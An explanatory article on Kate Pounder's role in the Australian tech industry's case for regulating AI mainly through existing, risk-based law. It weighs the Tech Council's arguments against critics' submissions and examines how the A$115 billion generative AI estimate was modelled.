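# Kate Pounder and the tech industry's case on AI regulation in Australia

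## Who is Kate Pounder, and when did she speak for the tech industry?

Kate Pounder is an Australian technology policy specialist. She was the founding chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, the technology sector's main lobby group, from mid-2021 until 2 February 2024. In that job she argued that Australia should govern artificial intelligence mainly through existing laws, adding new rules only in proportion to the risk. In 2025 she began working on Australian policy for OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT.

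Her position relies on three terms from regulatory policy. Technology-neutral law applies whatever technology a person or firm uses. For example, a lender that unlawfully discriminates against a customer breaks anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, so the rules for software that screens job applicants would be stricter than those for a spam filter. A standalone AI Act is a single statute governing AI across the economy, like the European Union's. The EU's Act is also risk-based, but a country can have risk-based rules without such a statute by adding duties that increase with risk to the laws its regulators already enforce.

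### From policy jobs to consulting

Pounder spent about 15 years in technology policy before she became a consultant. A biography from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) lists her employers in those years as the federal government, the television broadcaster Network Ten, the employers' association Australian Industry Group, and the research institute National ICT Australia (NICTA). At NICTA she helped commercialise new technologies, according to Powerhouse, the Sydney museum that later made her a trustee.

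Pounder then spent about seven years in consulting. According to *Technology Council of Australia names Kate Pounder as inaugural CEO* (2021), a profile on the trade site Consultancy.com.au, she worked for three years at McKinsey & Company, where she was one of the leaders of the Australian public sector practice. She was then a director of AlphaBeta, a small strategy and data analysis firm, for two and a half years. The business news outlet Capital Brief reports in *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire* that she and Andrew Charlton built AlphaBeta and sold it to the global consultancy Accenture. Pounder stayed on at Accenture for 16 months as a managing director. Charlton went into politics, and by 2025 was the federal assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy.

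### The Tech Council of Australia

The Tech Council launched in August 2021 to do research, advise on policy and lobby for the whole sector. The Australian arms of Google and Microsoft were founding members. Robyn Denholm, who also chaired the carmaker Tesla, was its first chair, and the board included Scott Farquhar of the software company Atlassian and Anthony Eisen of the payments company Afterpay. Membership grew from 24 to 100 in under eight weeks, and Mathers reported in *Kate Pounder resigns as CEO of Tech Council of Australia* that it had passed 160 by January 2024. The members include companies that any Australian law on AI would bind, so the council has an interest in such a law, though that alone is no reason to think its views are wrong.

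The group first made an economic case for the sector. It wanted the sector to be worth almost A$250 billion within a decade and to employ more than a million people by 2025, up from about 860,000. The baseline came from Accenture, where Pounder had just been a managing director. Accenture's research put the sector's direct and indirect contribution at A$167 billion, or 8.5 per cent of GDP. Pounder herself spoke about jobs at the time, saying that Australia now had more software engineers and developers than plumbers or hairdressers, and that one in 16 working Australians held a tech job.

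The Labor party took up the Tech Council's target of 1.2 million tech-related jobs by 2030 before the 2022 election, which it won. Brandon How, in *Tech Council chief Kate Pounder steps down*, also credits the group with a new "Skills in Demand" visa, which made it easier for people earning A$135,000 or more to live and work in Australia, and with joint work with the government on a digital internship program. When Pounder resigned, Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, wrote in *Statement on Kate Pounder* of her "influential role" in the decision to set the jobs target. Ministers are usually generous in farewell statements, but this one fits the sequence of events. These gains are evidence that ministers listened to her, but they all concern jobs, training and migration, so they provide little evidence of how far she influenced the government on AI law.

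### Her dates and the government's

Australia's debate on AI rules lasted several years, and the Tech Council changed leaders partway through, so it is easy to mistakenly credit Pounder with a submission that someone else oversaw. The table lists the main policy steps and who led the council at the time of each.

| Date | Event | Head of the Tech Council |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Government discussion paper on safe and responsible AI | Kate Pounder |
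| January 2024 | Government's interim response | Kate Pounder |
| 2 February 2024 | Pounder leaves | Ryan Black takes over as acting chief |
| From March 2024 | Senate inquiry on adopting AI | Ryan Black, then Damian Kassabgi from mid-June |
| September 2024 | Paper proposing mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Damian Kassabgi |
| 2025 | Pounder starts work for OpenAI | Damian Kassabgi |

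Pounder announced her resignation in January 2024, saying a family health matter meant she needed to travel less and stay in Canberra. Black, previously the group's head of public policy, ran it for about five months. Kassabgi, a former Afterpay and Uber executive, took over in June, according to iTnews' *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA*. Pounder therefore led neither the group's Senate committee campaign nor its response to the guardrails paper. The campaign began under Black, since the committee was already holding public hearings in May 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, and the response came under Kassabgi.

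Pounder left the Tech Council in February 2024. How's report gives 2 February as her last day, after almost three years in a job she had started in mid-2021, and a biography that OpenAI's lobbying firm sent to the industry minister's office in 2025 gives February 2024. At least one trade report puts her exit a year too early, in early 2023. That would mean she left before the government published its discussion paper, and that the Tech Council's 2023 submissions could not be hers.

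Farquhar was chair of the Tech Council by December 2025, when Startup Daily (2025) reported that its ten-member board included several tech billionaires and that Paul Fletcher, a former federal communications minister, was joining it. Kate Cornick, previously head of Victoria's start-up agency, was due to replace Kassabgi on 5 May 2026, according to Capital Brief's *LaunchVic's Kate Cornick to join Tech Council as new CEO*.

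### Work for OpenAI

OpenAI had a lobbyist in Canberra before Pounder took a role with the company. Capital Brief reported in *OpenAI enlists local lobbyist as regulation looms* that the government relations firm Bourke Street Advisory had listed OpenAI as a client on the federal lobbyist register, about a year and a half after ChatGPT reached Australia. Pounder's role became public in mid-2025. She told Capital Brief that she was taking it because this was "such a momentous time for Australia". She said that a company that had done so much to bring in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code in response to a prompt) ought to contribute to policy reviews, and that it was important that "Australian decision makers get to question them directly".

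Her arrival coincided with a campaign by OpenAI (2025), which launched an Economic Blueprint for Australia, compiled with the consultancy Mandala, on 1 July 2025. The Blueprint criticised Australia's "wait and see" approach to AI and cited a possible gain of A$115 billion a year by 2030. According to Capital Brief, it asked for tax breaks for businesses that adopt AI, a national training program, access to government data for public-interest uses, and data centres to be treated as seriously as critical infrastructure. It also called for clearer, "common-sense" rules on responsible use and counted copyright law among the barriers facing AI developers, according to a summary officials prepared for the industry minister, Tim Ayres. None of its ten headline proposals was for an AI statute. Nothing in the public record identifies Pounder as the Blueprint's author.

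She took part in presenting OpenAI to the government. This account, and much of what is known about her work, comes from papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) released in 2026 under freedom of information law. They list her among four people from OpenAI due to meet Ayres at Parliament House at 8am on 30 June 2025, the day before the launch. The company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, led the group. Officials also expected the company to raise OpenAI for Countries, its program for building data centres and offering customised versions of ChatGPT in partnership with governments. In *Kate Pounder, OpenAI and the potential for Stargate in Australia*, Riley saw the visit as an opening for large investment under Stargate, OpenAI's US$500 billion infrastructure program. OpenAI wanted Australia as a customer and a place to build, and the rules on AI were one subject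 among several.

Pounder emailed ministers' offices from August to December 2025, often about publicity. On 22 August she told Ayres's office in confidence that OpenAI was about to announce a Sydney office, and asked whether the minister would like to comment. Later she circulated run sheets and draft media releases for "OpenAI for Australia", a package OpenAI announced on 5 December. The package included a preliminary agreement with the data centre company NEXTDC and a plan to train more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses in AI skills.

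Two other exchanges concerned policy more directly. In October she sent an adviser a briefing on OpenAI's new protections for users under 18, including age checks and parental controls, "in case this is raised with you". She had already given it to an adviser to Anika Wells, the communications minister. At 5.40pm on 1 December, a senior adviser to Ayres emailed her the National AI Plan, the government's main statement of AI policy, under embargo until 10 the next morning. Governments often give interested parties an early copy of a finished document, and a few hours overnight left no time to change this one, so the email is no evidence that she shaped the plan. It is good evidence that the minister's office regarded her as a contact worth keeping informed.

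The terms of Pounder's work for OpenAI are unclear, because none of the released papers sets out her contract. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025), written that September, describes her as "an Australian policy liaison for OpenAI", and the biography from June lists her as "Policy at OpenAI". Her email address ended in "c-openai.com", whereas her colleagues' ended in "openai.com", which hints that she was a contractor but does not prove it. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Australia's ambassador in Washington that Pounder was one of four people "driving much of the Australia portfolio".

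It is also uncertain whether she still holds the role. Her last dated email in the release is from 4 December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's regional policy head, Sandy Kunvatanagarn, handled the arrangements when the government wanted to meet the company at a summit in India. In March OpenAI hired Brent Thomas, formerly of TikTok and Airbnb, to run public policy for Australia and New Zealand, according to IT Brief Australia's *OpenAI hires Brent Thomas to lead public policy in ANZ* (2026). Capital Brief's *OpenAI adds former TikTok, Airbnb exec Brent Thomas to Sydney team* reported that he would start on 30 March. The appointment gave OpenAI a policy head in Sydney, but it does not establish whether Pounder left, stayed on under Thomas or had already finished.

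### The tie to Charlton

Pounder's history with Charlton raises a concern about conflict of interest. A company seeking favourable policy had engaged a former business colleague of the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, and people without such a connection might reasonably wonder whether they would get the same hearing. Neither of them hid the connection. At an OpenAI event in Sydney in July 2025, Charlton pointed Pounder out and joked that selling AlphaBeta was now among the "lesser achievements" on her resume. In September 2025, Everingham also listed her in *The Gig Guide* as a board member of the Tech Policy Design Institute, which advises on AI regulation among other subjects.

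The emails show that Charlton's office was in contact with Pounder, but not that it favoured her. In November 2025 his chief of staff wrote to her to arrange a follow-up discussion and copied in departmental officials, as a minister's office ordinarily would. DISR withheld dozens of pages from the release, citing exemptions for confidential material and commercially valuable information, so the released emails don't rule out favouritism.

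OpenAI also probably had little need of the connection, since a company of its size can get meetings without one. Charlton met its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in August 2025, shortly before the company announced its Sydney office. But Capital Brief's *How Labor and CBA enticed OpenAI to Australian shores* found that OpenAI had applied to register an Australian subsidiary in May, and the government was itself seeking investment from AI companies. When Friar wrote to the ambassador, Kevin Rudd, Rudd copied the offices of Ayres and Charlton into his reply.

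Pounder's remark about decision makers questioning OpenAI directly comes closest to a reply, although she offered it as a reason for taking the job, not as a response to a complaint. The remark has some merit, because ministers writing rules for AI developers do need to hear from them. But it supports contact between OpenAI and the government without addressing the worry about Charlton, which is whether everyone else gets the same access.

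## What rules for AI did Pounder argue for, and do the arguments hold?

Pounder set out her views on AI law during her last eight months at the Tech Council, while the federal government was deciding whether Australia needed new rules.

### Her own statements

The government published a discussion paper on AI in June 2023. In a Tech Council of Australia statement the same day, Pounder called it "a common misconception that AI in Australia is unregulated". She said that privacy, anti-discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and workplace safety laws already applied. She also said it was time to discuss "whether stronger governance regimes are needed", which she thought mattered as much for investment certainty as for protecting consumers. She backed the proposal by Ed Husic, the industry minister, to assess the existing laws first and then identify the gaps. She said any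 intervention after that had to be proportionate to the risk.

She was more specific about the gaps in two interviews in mid-2023. In Digital Nation's *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation*, she said they would appear where AI had created uses that existing laws were not written for. Her main example was privacy. She said Australia had not properly updated its Privacy Act in years, and that accurate and fair AI would be harder to get without good rules on data. Her other example was copyright, where she worried about limits on training data. In Digital Nation's *What AI regulation might look like in Australia*, she said she wanted a methodical approach so that the rules would work, "not because we want to slow down regulation". She expected the work never to end, because new uses would keep appearing, and she left room for AI-specific rules where a new use might warrant them.

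The Australian Government first responded on 17 January 2024, in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, through either amendments or a new Act, and leave low-risk uses largely alone. Meanwhile, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard.

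Pounder welcomed this as "the best way to balance innovation" with safety, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. She told SmartCompany that it was "pretty sensible" to treat AI in accounting software differently from AI in a medical device or a car. She supported the voluntary standard and asked for industry expertise on the government's planned advisory group. She wanted medical experts to help set the tests for health. She said health regulators had decades of experience with new technology, and that "letting them continue to do their jobs" was probably the best way to keep medical products safe.

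It is hard to tell from Pounder's welcome whether she would have accepted a new Act. The government had not yet chosen between an Act and amendments to existing laws, so people who disagreed with each other could all approve of the document. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), welcomed it as recognition that existing laws were inadequate.

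### The Tech Council's plan

The Tech Council of Australia made two submissions on AI law in 2023 while Pounder led it, and they went further than her own statements. She had suggested that new laws might be unnecessary where existing ones worked, but the council rejected a standalone AI Act outright. It did so first in its submission to the federal consultation, which InnovationAus quoted at length in *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, and again in October in its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023).

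The council began with the law already in force, adding competition law and company directors' duties to Pounder's list of technology-neutral laws. Specialist regulators cover riskier products, and one of them, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had already published guidance on software-based medical devices. The council also counted international technical standards and companies' own practices, such as testing a system for weaknesses, as part of the existing framework.

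It then conceded several gaps. Regulators had not made clear how existing laws applied to AI or how they would enforce them. Responsibility for a harm was also unclear when one company supplied the data, another built the system and a third used it. Australia had no model for coordinating AI policy, which risked inconsistent requirements. Privacy and copyright law were out of date, and government agencies arguably lagged behind private firms in managing their own AI.

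To fill these gaps, the council wanted regulators to issue guidance and governments to reform particular laws. It also proposed a temporary or permanent body of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to help regulators interpret the law. It wanted the strictest oversight for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, facial recognition, public-facing government services and defence. The council opposed a standalone Act, a single AI regulator and "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria".

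The council also wanted interoperability, meaning Australian rules compatible with other countries' rules and with international standards. Australia's market is small, so its tech companies have to sell abroad, and common rules make that easier. But this argument supports common rules, which might not be the ones Australia already has. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) pointed out in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Human Technology Institute's submission, that Australian companies that sell AI products in the European Union must comply with some EU laws anyway. For those companies, the most interoperable Australian rules might look a lot like Europe's.

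An appendix to the New South Wales submission gives the council's five principles for regulating the digital economy:

- Informed and coordinated: governments should take enough time, consult industry and experts, and check how a new rule fits with others.
- Proportionate: rules should target clearly defined problems according to risk, without raising barriers to entry or catching other parts of the sector by accident.
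- Timely: governments should give industry clear guidance but avoid acting too early, because premature rules can fall hardest on start-ups.
- Consistent and interoperable: rules should align, where appropriate, with other Australian and overseas rules.
- Biased towards innovation and growth: governments should encourage early, responsible use of technology and avoid technical requirements that date quickly.

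None of the five principles makes protecting people from harm an aim in its own right, although the council said elsewhere that it supported safeguards. They would help a regulator avoid overreaching, but are of little use in judging whether it has done too little. Davis and colleagues wanted regulators to measure risk by the likely effect on people's legal rights, and wanted those people to have accessible ways to complain and seek redress.

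The council's support for risk-based regulation did not set it apart either. The Australian Government found a consensus for that approach among the submissions, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) listed Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI among the supporters in a survey. Deciding who would rate the risk was harder. According to HSF Kramer, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society warned that some parties may have an incentive to underestimate it. The Tech Council expected organisations to assess their own risks regularly. It listed outside audits among good industry practices, but did not ask governments to make them compulsory.

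### Is AI like manufacturing?

The council's main argument against a standalone Act was that AI is "the 21st century equivalent of manufacturing". Both cover many techniques used to make many products for many settings. Australia has no Manufacturing Act. Instead, the TGA regulates medical products, food authorities enforce food standards, and the competition and consumer regulator oversees product safety. The council thought this system had "worked well for decades" and that adding a layer of AI law would cause confusion.

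The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches safe and accountable AI, agreed with much of this. In its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) wanted existing sector and general laws to cover particular uses of AI, because AI-specific rules could duplicate those laws and developers might escape them by altering a product so that it no longer met the definition of AI. They also argued that a regulator cannot tell from a single risk rating which safeguard to require. A system might be likely to discriminate but unlikely to spread misinformation, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. The same objection applies to relying on the broad high-risk and low-risk categories that Pounder welcomed.

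McCalman and colleagues disagreed with the council over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A face recognition system does only one job, so it cannot misinterpret a blood test. A general-purpose model can attempt a huge range of tasks, and its developers do not design each ability into it. Abilities emerge as developers train models with more computing power, and tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. The danger exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so rules for particular uses come too late. McCalman and colleagues wanted developers to show that such models were safe before releasing them, as the makers of drugs and genetically modified organisms must.

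This reply is strong, and the manufacturing analogy supports it. Australia has no general law on manufacturing, but it does have special rules for hazardous technologies such as nuclear and gene technology. A law on frontier models would fit that pattern. The council's New South Wales submission mentioned these models only when citing the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI's own 2023 submission recommended registration and licensing requirements for future foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. On this point OpenAI, where Pounder later worked, wanted more regulation than the council did when she led it.

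The manufacturing analogy is therefore a good argument against one detailed statute for every use of AI, but not against a narrow law on the most capable models. In January 2024 the government said it would consider specific duties covering such models.

### Would a single regulator drain expertise from the others?

The council predicted that a single AI regulator would lead to "siloed expertise and capability loss across government and regulators". Privacy, consumer and medical regulators would have less reason to learn about AI, even though they would still encounter it in their own work. This is plausible, but the council gave no example of it happening.

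The prediction also does not fit some of what critics proposed. Davis and colleagues wanted an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business, watch for new risks and coordinate policy. They did not list enforcement among its functions. The commissioner would be similar to the council's own expert body, but permanent and with its independence protected by law. McCalman and colleagues wanted a similar body, partly so that regulators would not each have to build the same expertise. If AI specialists are scarce, sharing them could leave the existing regulators better off.

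The council's worry applies better to the proposal from the consumer group CHOICE, whose *Submission to the DISR* called for an AI Commissioner with criminal and civil penalty powers, who could intervene in a market when consumers suffered significant harm. The commissioner would have needed many specialist staff. But CHOICE also wanted stronger laws for particular sectors, so its commissioner would have worked alongside the existing regulators.

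An advisory body can explain the law to a regulator, but it cannot help a person to whom the law gives no remedy. According to HSF Kramer, the ARC Centre said some AI harms had no legal remedy. The council's plan would help people harmed in those ways only if its targeted reforms created the missing remedies.

### Would strict rules drive investment away?

In its federal submission, the council warned that AI-specific rules, combined with tighter rules in areas such as copyright, "would risk driving capability and investment offshore". It used almost the same sentence in New South Wales, but there it warned of investment leaving "the state". It gave no figures, examples or source for the New South Wales warning, and InnovationAus's quotation of the federal one includes none. Moving from Sydney to Melbourne is very different from leaving Australia, so the repeated wording suggests that the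 council was expressing a general worry rather than reporting a finding about either move.

The only investment figure in the New South Wales submission is that Australia attracted 0.3 per cent of the world's venture capital, based on data for 2017 to 2021. This shows that investment was low when Australia had no AI Act, but not how an Act would affect it.

The case against unusual rules is stronger than the case against strict ones. Davis and colleagues, who favoured a limited AI Act, accepted that multinational companies save money by using the same compliance measures across countries, and that some avoid markets with special requirements. This gives Australia a reason to align its rules with those of larger markets, whether those rules are strict or light.

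Some later evidence does concern the strictness of rules. After Pounder had left the council, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, said the EU's AI Act had led major technology companies to delay releasing their latest models in Europe or to withhold them. If so, strict rules can reduce consumers' and businesses' access to products. But a company that delays a product has not necessarily moved its investment, and Europe's experience may not apply to Australia's much smaller market.

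Critics also made economic claims without measuring the effects. Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) argued that clear rules help innovation because companies know what to expect and the public is more willing to use their products. The group, which campaigns for stronger technology regulation, relied on an analysis by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and offered no investment data. Pounder had made a similar point about certainty. The council's warning about investment is the weakest of its three main arguments, though nobody in the 2023 debate showed it was wrong.

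### Voluntary rules and the Law Council's middle position

Reset.Tech Australia had firmer evidence against voluntary rules and co-regulation, in which industry drafts a code and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Industry groups had drafted safety codes for Australia, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, rejected them as too weak. On the second attempt, the commissioner accepted six, finally rejected two, and began writing replacements for them. A separate code on misinformation was voluntary, and only eight platforms had signed it, not including Telegram.

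These cases concern online content, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They are also stronger evidence against voluntary codes than against co-regulation, because the commissioner could insist on changes. They give reason to doubt how much the voluntary standard Pounder supported could achieve alone, though most of her case relied on existing laws, which are binding. The government reported broad agreement among submissions that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm.

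The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, took a position between the two sides. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, it called for a "strengthened and precautionary approach" wherever existing laws proved insufficient. It wanted to widen existing laws and, where necessary, add new targeted ones. Its first priorities included facial recognition, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and AI-generated scams. It also wanted reform of automated government decisions after Robodebt, the welfare debt recovery scheme that a royal commission had just investigated.

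Yet the Law Council opposed a comprehensive AI Act. In the full submission, which it later attached to its *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), it argued that no single mechanism, such as a ban or a standalone AI law, protects people adequately. It proposed a taskforce across government departments to coordinate the work. Davis and colleagues also rejected an EU-style statute. Their AI Act would have defined key terms, set up the commissioner and given the minister power to make rules, but left most duties in other laws.

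The tech industry was therefore not alone in opposing a comprehensive Act. The Tech Council differed from these critics mainly over how much binding law Australia should add and how far that law should require companies to prevent harm in advance. On prevention, the government's January 2024 finding went against the view that existing laws were nearly enough.

### An AI diagnostic tool under each approach

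Suppose a company uses an overseas developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that looks for tumours in chest scans, then sells the tool to a hospital. The table compares Pounder's approach, supplemented by details from the Tech Council, with a hypothetical standalone Act. The Act combines features of the EU's law, which treats medical devices as high-risk, with duties that the Australian government was considering in January 2024.

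| Who | Pounder's approach | Standalone AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that builds the tool | Meets the TGA's rules, along with privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law | Also tests the tool before and after release, and reports its limits, under the Act |
| Hospital that uses it | Follows existing health, privacy and anti-discrimination law, with guidance on its share of responsibility | Also trains staff and monitors the tool's performance under the Act |
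| Developer of the general-purpose model | Follows general laws where they apply, and voluntary standards | Has its own duties under the Act |
| Regulators | The TGA leads on safety, with advice from the expert body | The TGA shares the work with whoever enforces the Act |

Suppose the tool misses more tumours in women because the company trained it mostly on men's scans. Under Pounder's approach, the TGA's medical experts might find the problem before the tool reached patients. If they did not, an injured patient would rely on existing law, and the company, the hospital and the model's developer might each blame another. The council had conceded that this kind of responsibility was unclear. A standalone Act could assign it in advance by requiring the company to check its data and the hospital to monitor its results. The Act would not settle every case, because, as Davis and colleagues noted,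 liability is hard to divide when several developers have contributed to one system.

The two approaches would treat the tool itself fairly similarly, because the TGA would regulate it under either one. A second regulator might add cost for a small gain in safety, and the government said it would try to use existing requirements wherever a high-risk setting already had mandatory guardrails. The approaches differ more on the general-purpose model, whose developer would have specific duties only under the Act.

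Medicine and cars are favourable examples for Pounder because both already have detailed safety rules and experienced regulators. Software that screens job applicants is a harder case. Anti-discrimination law applies to it, but an applicant usually has to complain after being rejected, and may be unable to find out how the software reached its decision. A duty to test the software for bias before using it would change much more in hiring than in a hospital. Parliament could create that duty by amending anti-discrimination law, which would fit Pounder's approach, or by passing an AI Act.

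## How was the estimate of A$115 billion a year made, and what does it show?

The Tech Council had no figures for the investment that strict rules might drive away, but it had estimated what Australia could gain from AI. In July 2023, while Pounder led it, the council and Microsoft forecast that generative AI could add A$45 billion, A$75 billion or A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, depending on whether adoption was slow, medium or fast. Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia's *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023) puts this range at 2 to 5 per cent of the economy. About 70 per cent of the gain would come from workers producing more, 20 per cent from better work and 10 per cent from new products and services.

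Pounder used the forecast to argue for adopting AI quickly. In the launch statement, Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia’s economy by 2030*, she said the economy needed "a productivity shot in the arm". InnovationAus quoted her as saying that Australia "must ensure swift and responsible adoption" to get the full benefit. iTnews' *Adoption of generative AI could unlock billions for Australia* also attributes to her a call to train workers, "provide regulatory clarity" and encourage responsible practices, but the launch statement does not present that sentence as a quotation. She did not say in any of these remarks that lighter rules would produce the higher figure.

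### From job tasks to dollars

The modellers started with O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation and the time workers spend on them, and matched it to Australian jobs. They set aside tasks that do not involve language, mathematics or code, such as moving materials. These take up about 30 per cent of working time. They then checked each remaining task against three criteria:

- It requires dealing with another person.
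- It is non-routine or loosely defined.
- Law, ethics or social convention requires a human to be involved.

The modellers assumed AI could automate tasks that met none of the criteria, such as reconciling financial data. If a task met one, they assumed AI could augment it, meaning help a person do it better. If it met two or more, they counted no gain. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored the tasks, and people reviewed a random sample of GPT-4's answers. On average, AI could automate 22 per cent of task-hours and augment another 22 per cent.

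The gain from automation depends on what workers do with the time they save. The modellers assumed that telemarketers, the most exposed group, would move none of the hours they saved to other work, and that the least exposed workers would move all of them. On average, workers would move 93 per cent. Microsoft and the Tech Council called this a conservative assumption, not an employment forecast, and argued that AI mostly replaces tasks within jobs, not whole jobs. The federal employment department, DEWR, says AI's net effect on jobs "cannot be settled by theory or prediction".

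For augmented hours, the modellers added 20 per cent to the worker's wage to represent better work, then converted wages into economic output. The 20 per cent came from research by AlphaBeta, Pounder's former firm, which found that complex work pays that much more than work a machine could do. That finding is weak support for the assumption. Complex jobs pay more partly because they need scarcer skills, so the pay gap does not show that AI makes an accountant's hour 20 per cent more valuable.

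Finally, the modellers estimated how much of this potential Australia would reach by 2030. They assumed that generative AI would spread along the same S-shaped curve as the internet, slowly at first and then faster. They produced the three scenarios by treating 2023 as the equivalent of 1987, 1990 or 1993 for the internet.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet year matched to 2023 | 1987 | 1990 | 1993 |
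| Suitable task-hours using AI in 2030 | 13% | 21% | 33% |
| Productivity gains | A$30 billion | A$55 billion | A$80 billion |
| Quality gains | A$10 billion | A$15 billion | A$25 billion |
| New products and services | A$5 billion | A$5 billion | A$10 billion |
| Total a year | A$45 billion | A$75 billion | A$115 billion |

### Working the numbers

The productivity gains come from a short formula:

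extra output per hour = xt / (1 − x(1 − t))

Here x is the share of a worker's hours that AI automates, and t is the share of those hours that the worker moves to other tasks. The top line is the time moved to other tasks, and the bottom line is the total time still worked, which is slightly less than before because some of the automated hours are no longer worked.

In the fast scenario, AI automates 33 per cent of the 22 per cent of hours that are automatable, so x is 0.22 × 0.33, or about 0.073. With t at 0.93, output per hour rises by about 6.8 per cent. In the slow scenario, with 13 per cent adoption, it rises by 2.7 per cent. The fast result is about 2.5 times the slow one, and A$115 billion is about 2.6 times A$45 billion, so the adoption assumption accounts for nearly all of the range. Moving the matching internet year by three years changes the total by A$30 billion to A$40 billion.

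These percentages are about twice as high as the dollar figures imply. If A$115 billion is 5 per cent of the economy, the economy is worth about A$2.3 trillion, and A$80 billion of productivity gains is 3.5 per cent of that. In the slow scenario, A$30 billion is 1.3 per cent, while the formula gives 2.7 per cent.

Differences between occupations could explain part of the gap. Microsoft and the Tech Council estimated that AI could automate 36 per cent of an accountant's tasks and 30 per cent of a shop assistant's, but only 10 per cent of a solicitor's and 5 per cent of a nurse's. If most automated hours are in low-paid jobs, or in jobs where workers move few of those hours to other tasks, the gain will be smaller than an estimate based on averages. The second effect could close the gap alone only if it were very large, with workers moving 46 per cent of their automated hours to other tasks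 instead of 93 per cent. The modellers also expected automation to affect about one hour a week for the typical worker. The averages are equivalent to 1.1 hours of a 38-hour week in the slow scenario and 2.8 in the fast one, so the typical worker may be less exposed than the average.

The modellers also valued output using official statistics on industry wages and value added, not GDP, and a smaller base would reduce every gain. The quality gains allow a rough check. Multiplying 22 per cent of hours by 33 per cent adoption and a 20 per cent premium gives 1.5 per cent of the economy, or about A$33 billion. That is a third more than the published A$25 billion, whereas the productivity result is almost double the published figure. A smaller base therefore probably explains some of the gap and the mix of occupations the rest, but the published report has no full table of occupations to confirm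 this. The published gains are lower than the averages imply, so the error is at least on the cautious side.

### What the model leaves out

The scenarios differ in how fast AI spreads, and the modellers set that speed by choosing a year in the internet's history. They did not include regulation in the model or estimate how a testing duty, a licence or a new Act would change the speed. The forecast cannot show that lighter rules would bring A$115 billion, or that stricter ones would leave Australia with A$45 billion.

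Microsoft and the Tech Council discussed regulation separately from the model. They listed regulatory certainty and public trust among the conditions for adoption. They worried that Australian rules might diverge from global standards, and cited research that only a third of Australians trusted AI. Like Pounder, they wanted governments to clarify existing laws and look for gaps before deciding on AI-specific rules. If people avoid AI because they distrust it, well-designed rules could speed up adoption.

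The modellers also assumed that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was in 2023. AI has since advanced far beyond GPT-4, so it can probably do a larger share of work than they allowed for. Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The published method counts each automated hour as fully saved, without deducting the time people spend checking the results, although the report accepts elsewhere that people will need to check them.

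### Questions in the New South Wales parliament

The Tech Council of Australia cited the estimate in its October 2023 submission. Abigail Boyd, a member of the state's upper house, questioned it at a hearing on 8 March 2024, five weeks after Pounder left the council. Boyd asked how the council had derived the number, whether anyone had peer reviewed it and whether there were other studies, since it seemed to be the only estimate anyone mentioned.

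Ben Rice, the council's head of policy advocacy, answered that he was a lawyer, not an economist, and would welcome more modelling. He also told the NSW Legislative Council (2024) that much would depend on "regulatory settings across Federal and State governments", and that fast adoption would bring the higher figure. This was Rice's opinion and not a result of the model, though it may be true.

The council later sent the committee the full report, with a letter confirming that the research "was not peer reviewed" and covered only generative AI. The estimate could still be right, and the published method is detailed enough for outsiders to test much of it.

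The modellers made one check themselves, using an adapted version of a growth-accounting method by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Martin Baily and Anton Korinek, which adds the direct gain in workers' output to the later gain from faster innovation. This gave A$85 billion, compared with A$75 billion from their own method in the medium scenario. The similar result is some reassurance about the size of the gains at that level of adoption, but it does not help in choosing between the three scenarios.

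### How A$115 billion became the headline

The upper figure soon appeared without the other two. In evidence to the federal Senate inquiry, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, cited an estimate of "up to $115 billion in productivity gains", although productivity accounted for only A$80 billion of that. Steven Worrall of Microsoft told the same inquiry that forecasts put AI's contribution at up to A$115 billion a year. Both statements are in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. In July 2024 the Tech Council, by then led by Kassabgi, repeated the figure alongside a forecast of 200,000 AI jobs, according to iTnews' *Research predicts AI to create 200,000 jobs in Australia by 2030*.

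A year later, OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in Australia* (2025), credited its figure to the same 2023 report, but gave only the fast scenario and left out the word "generative".

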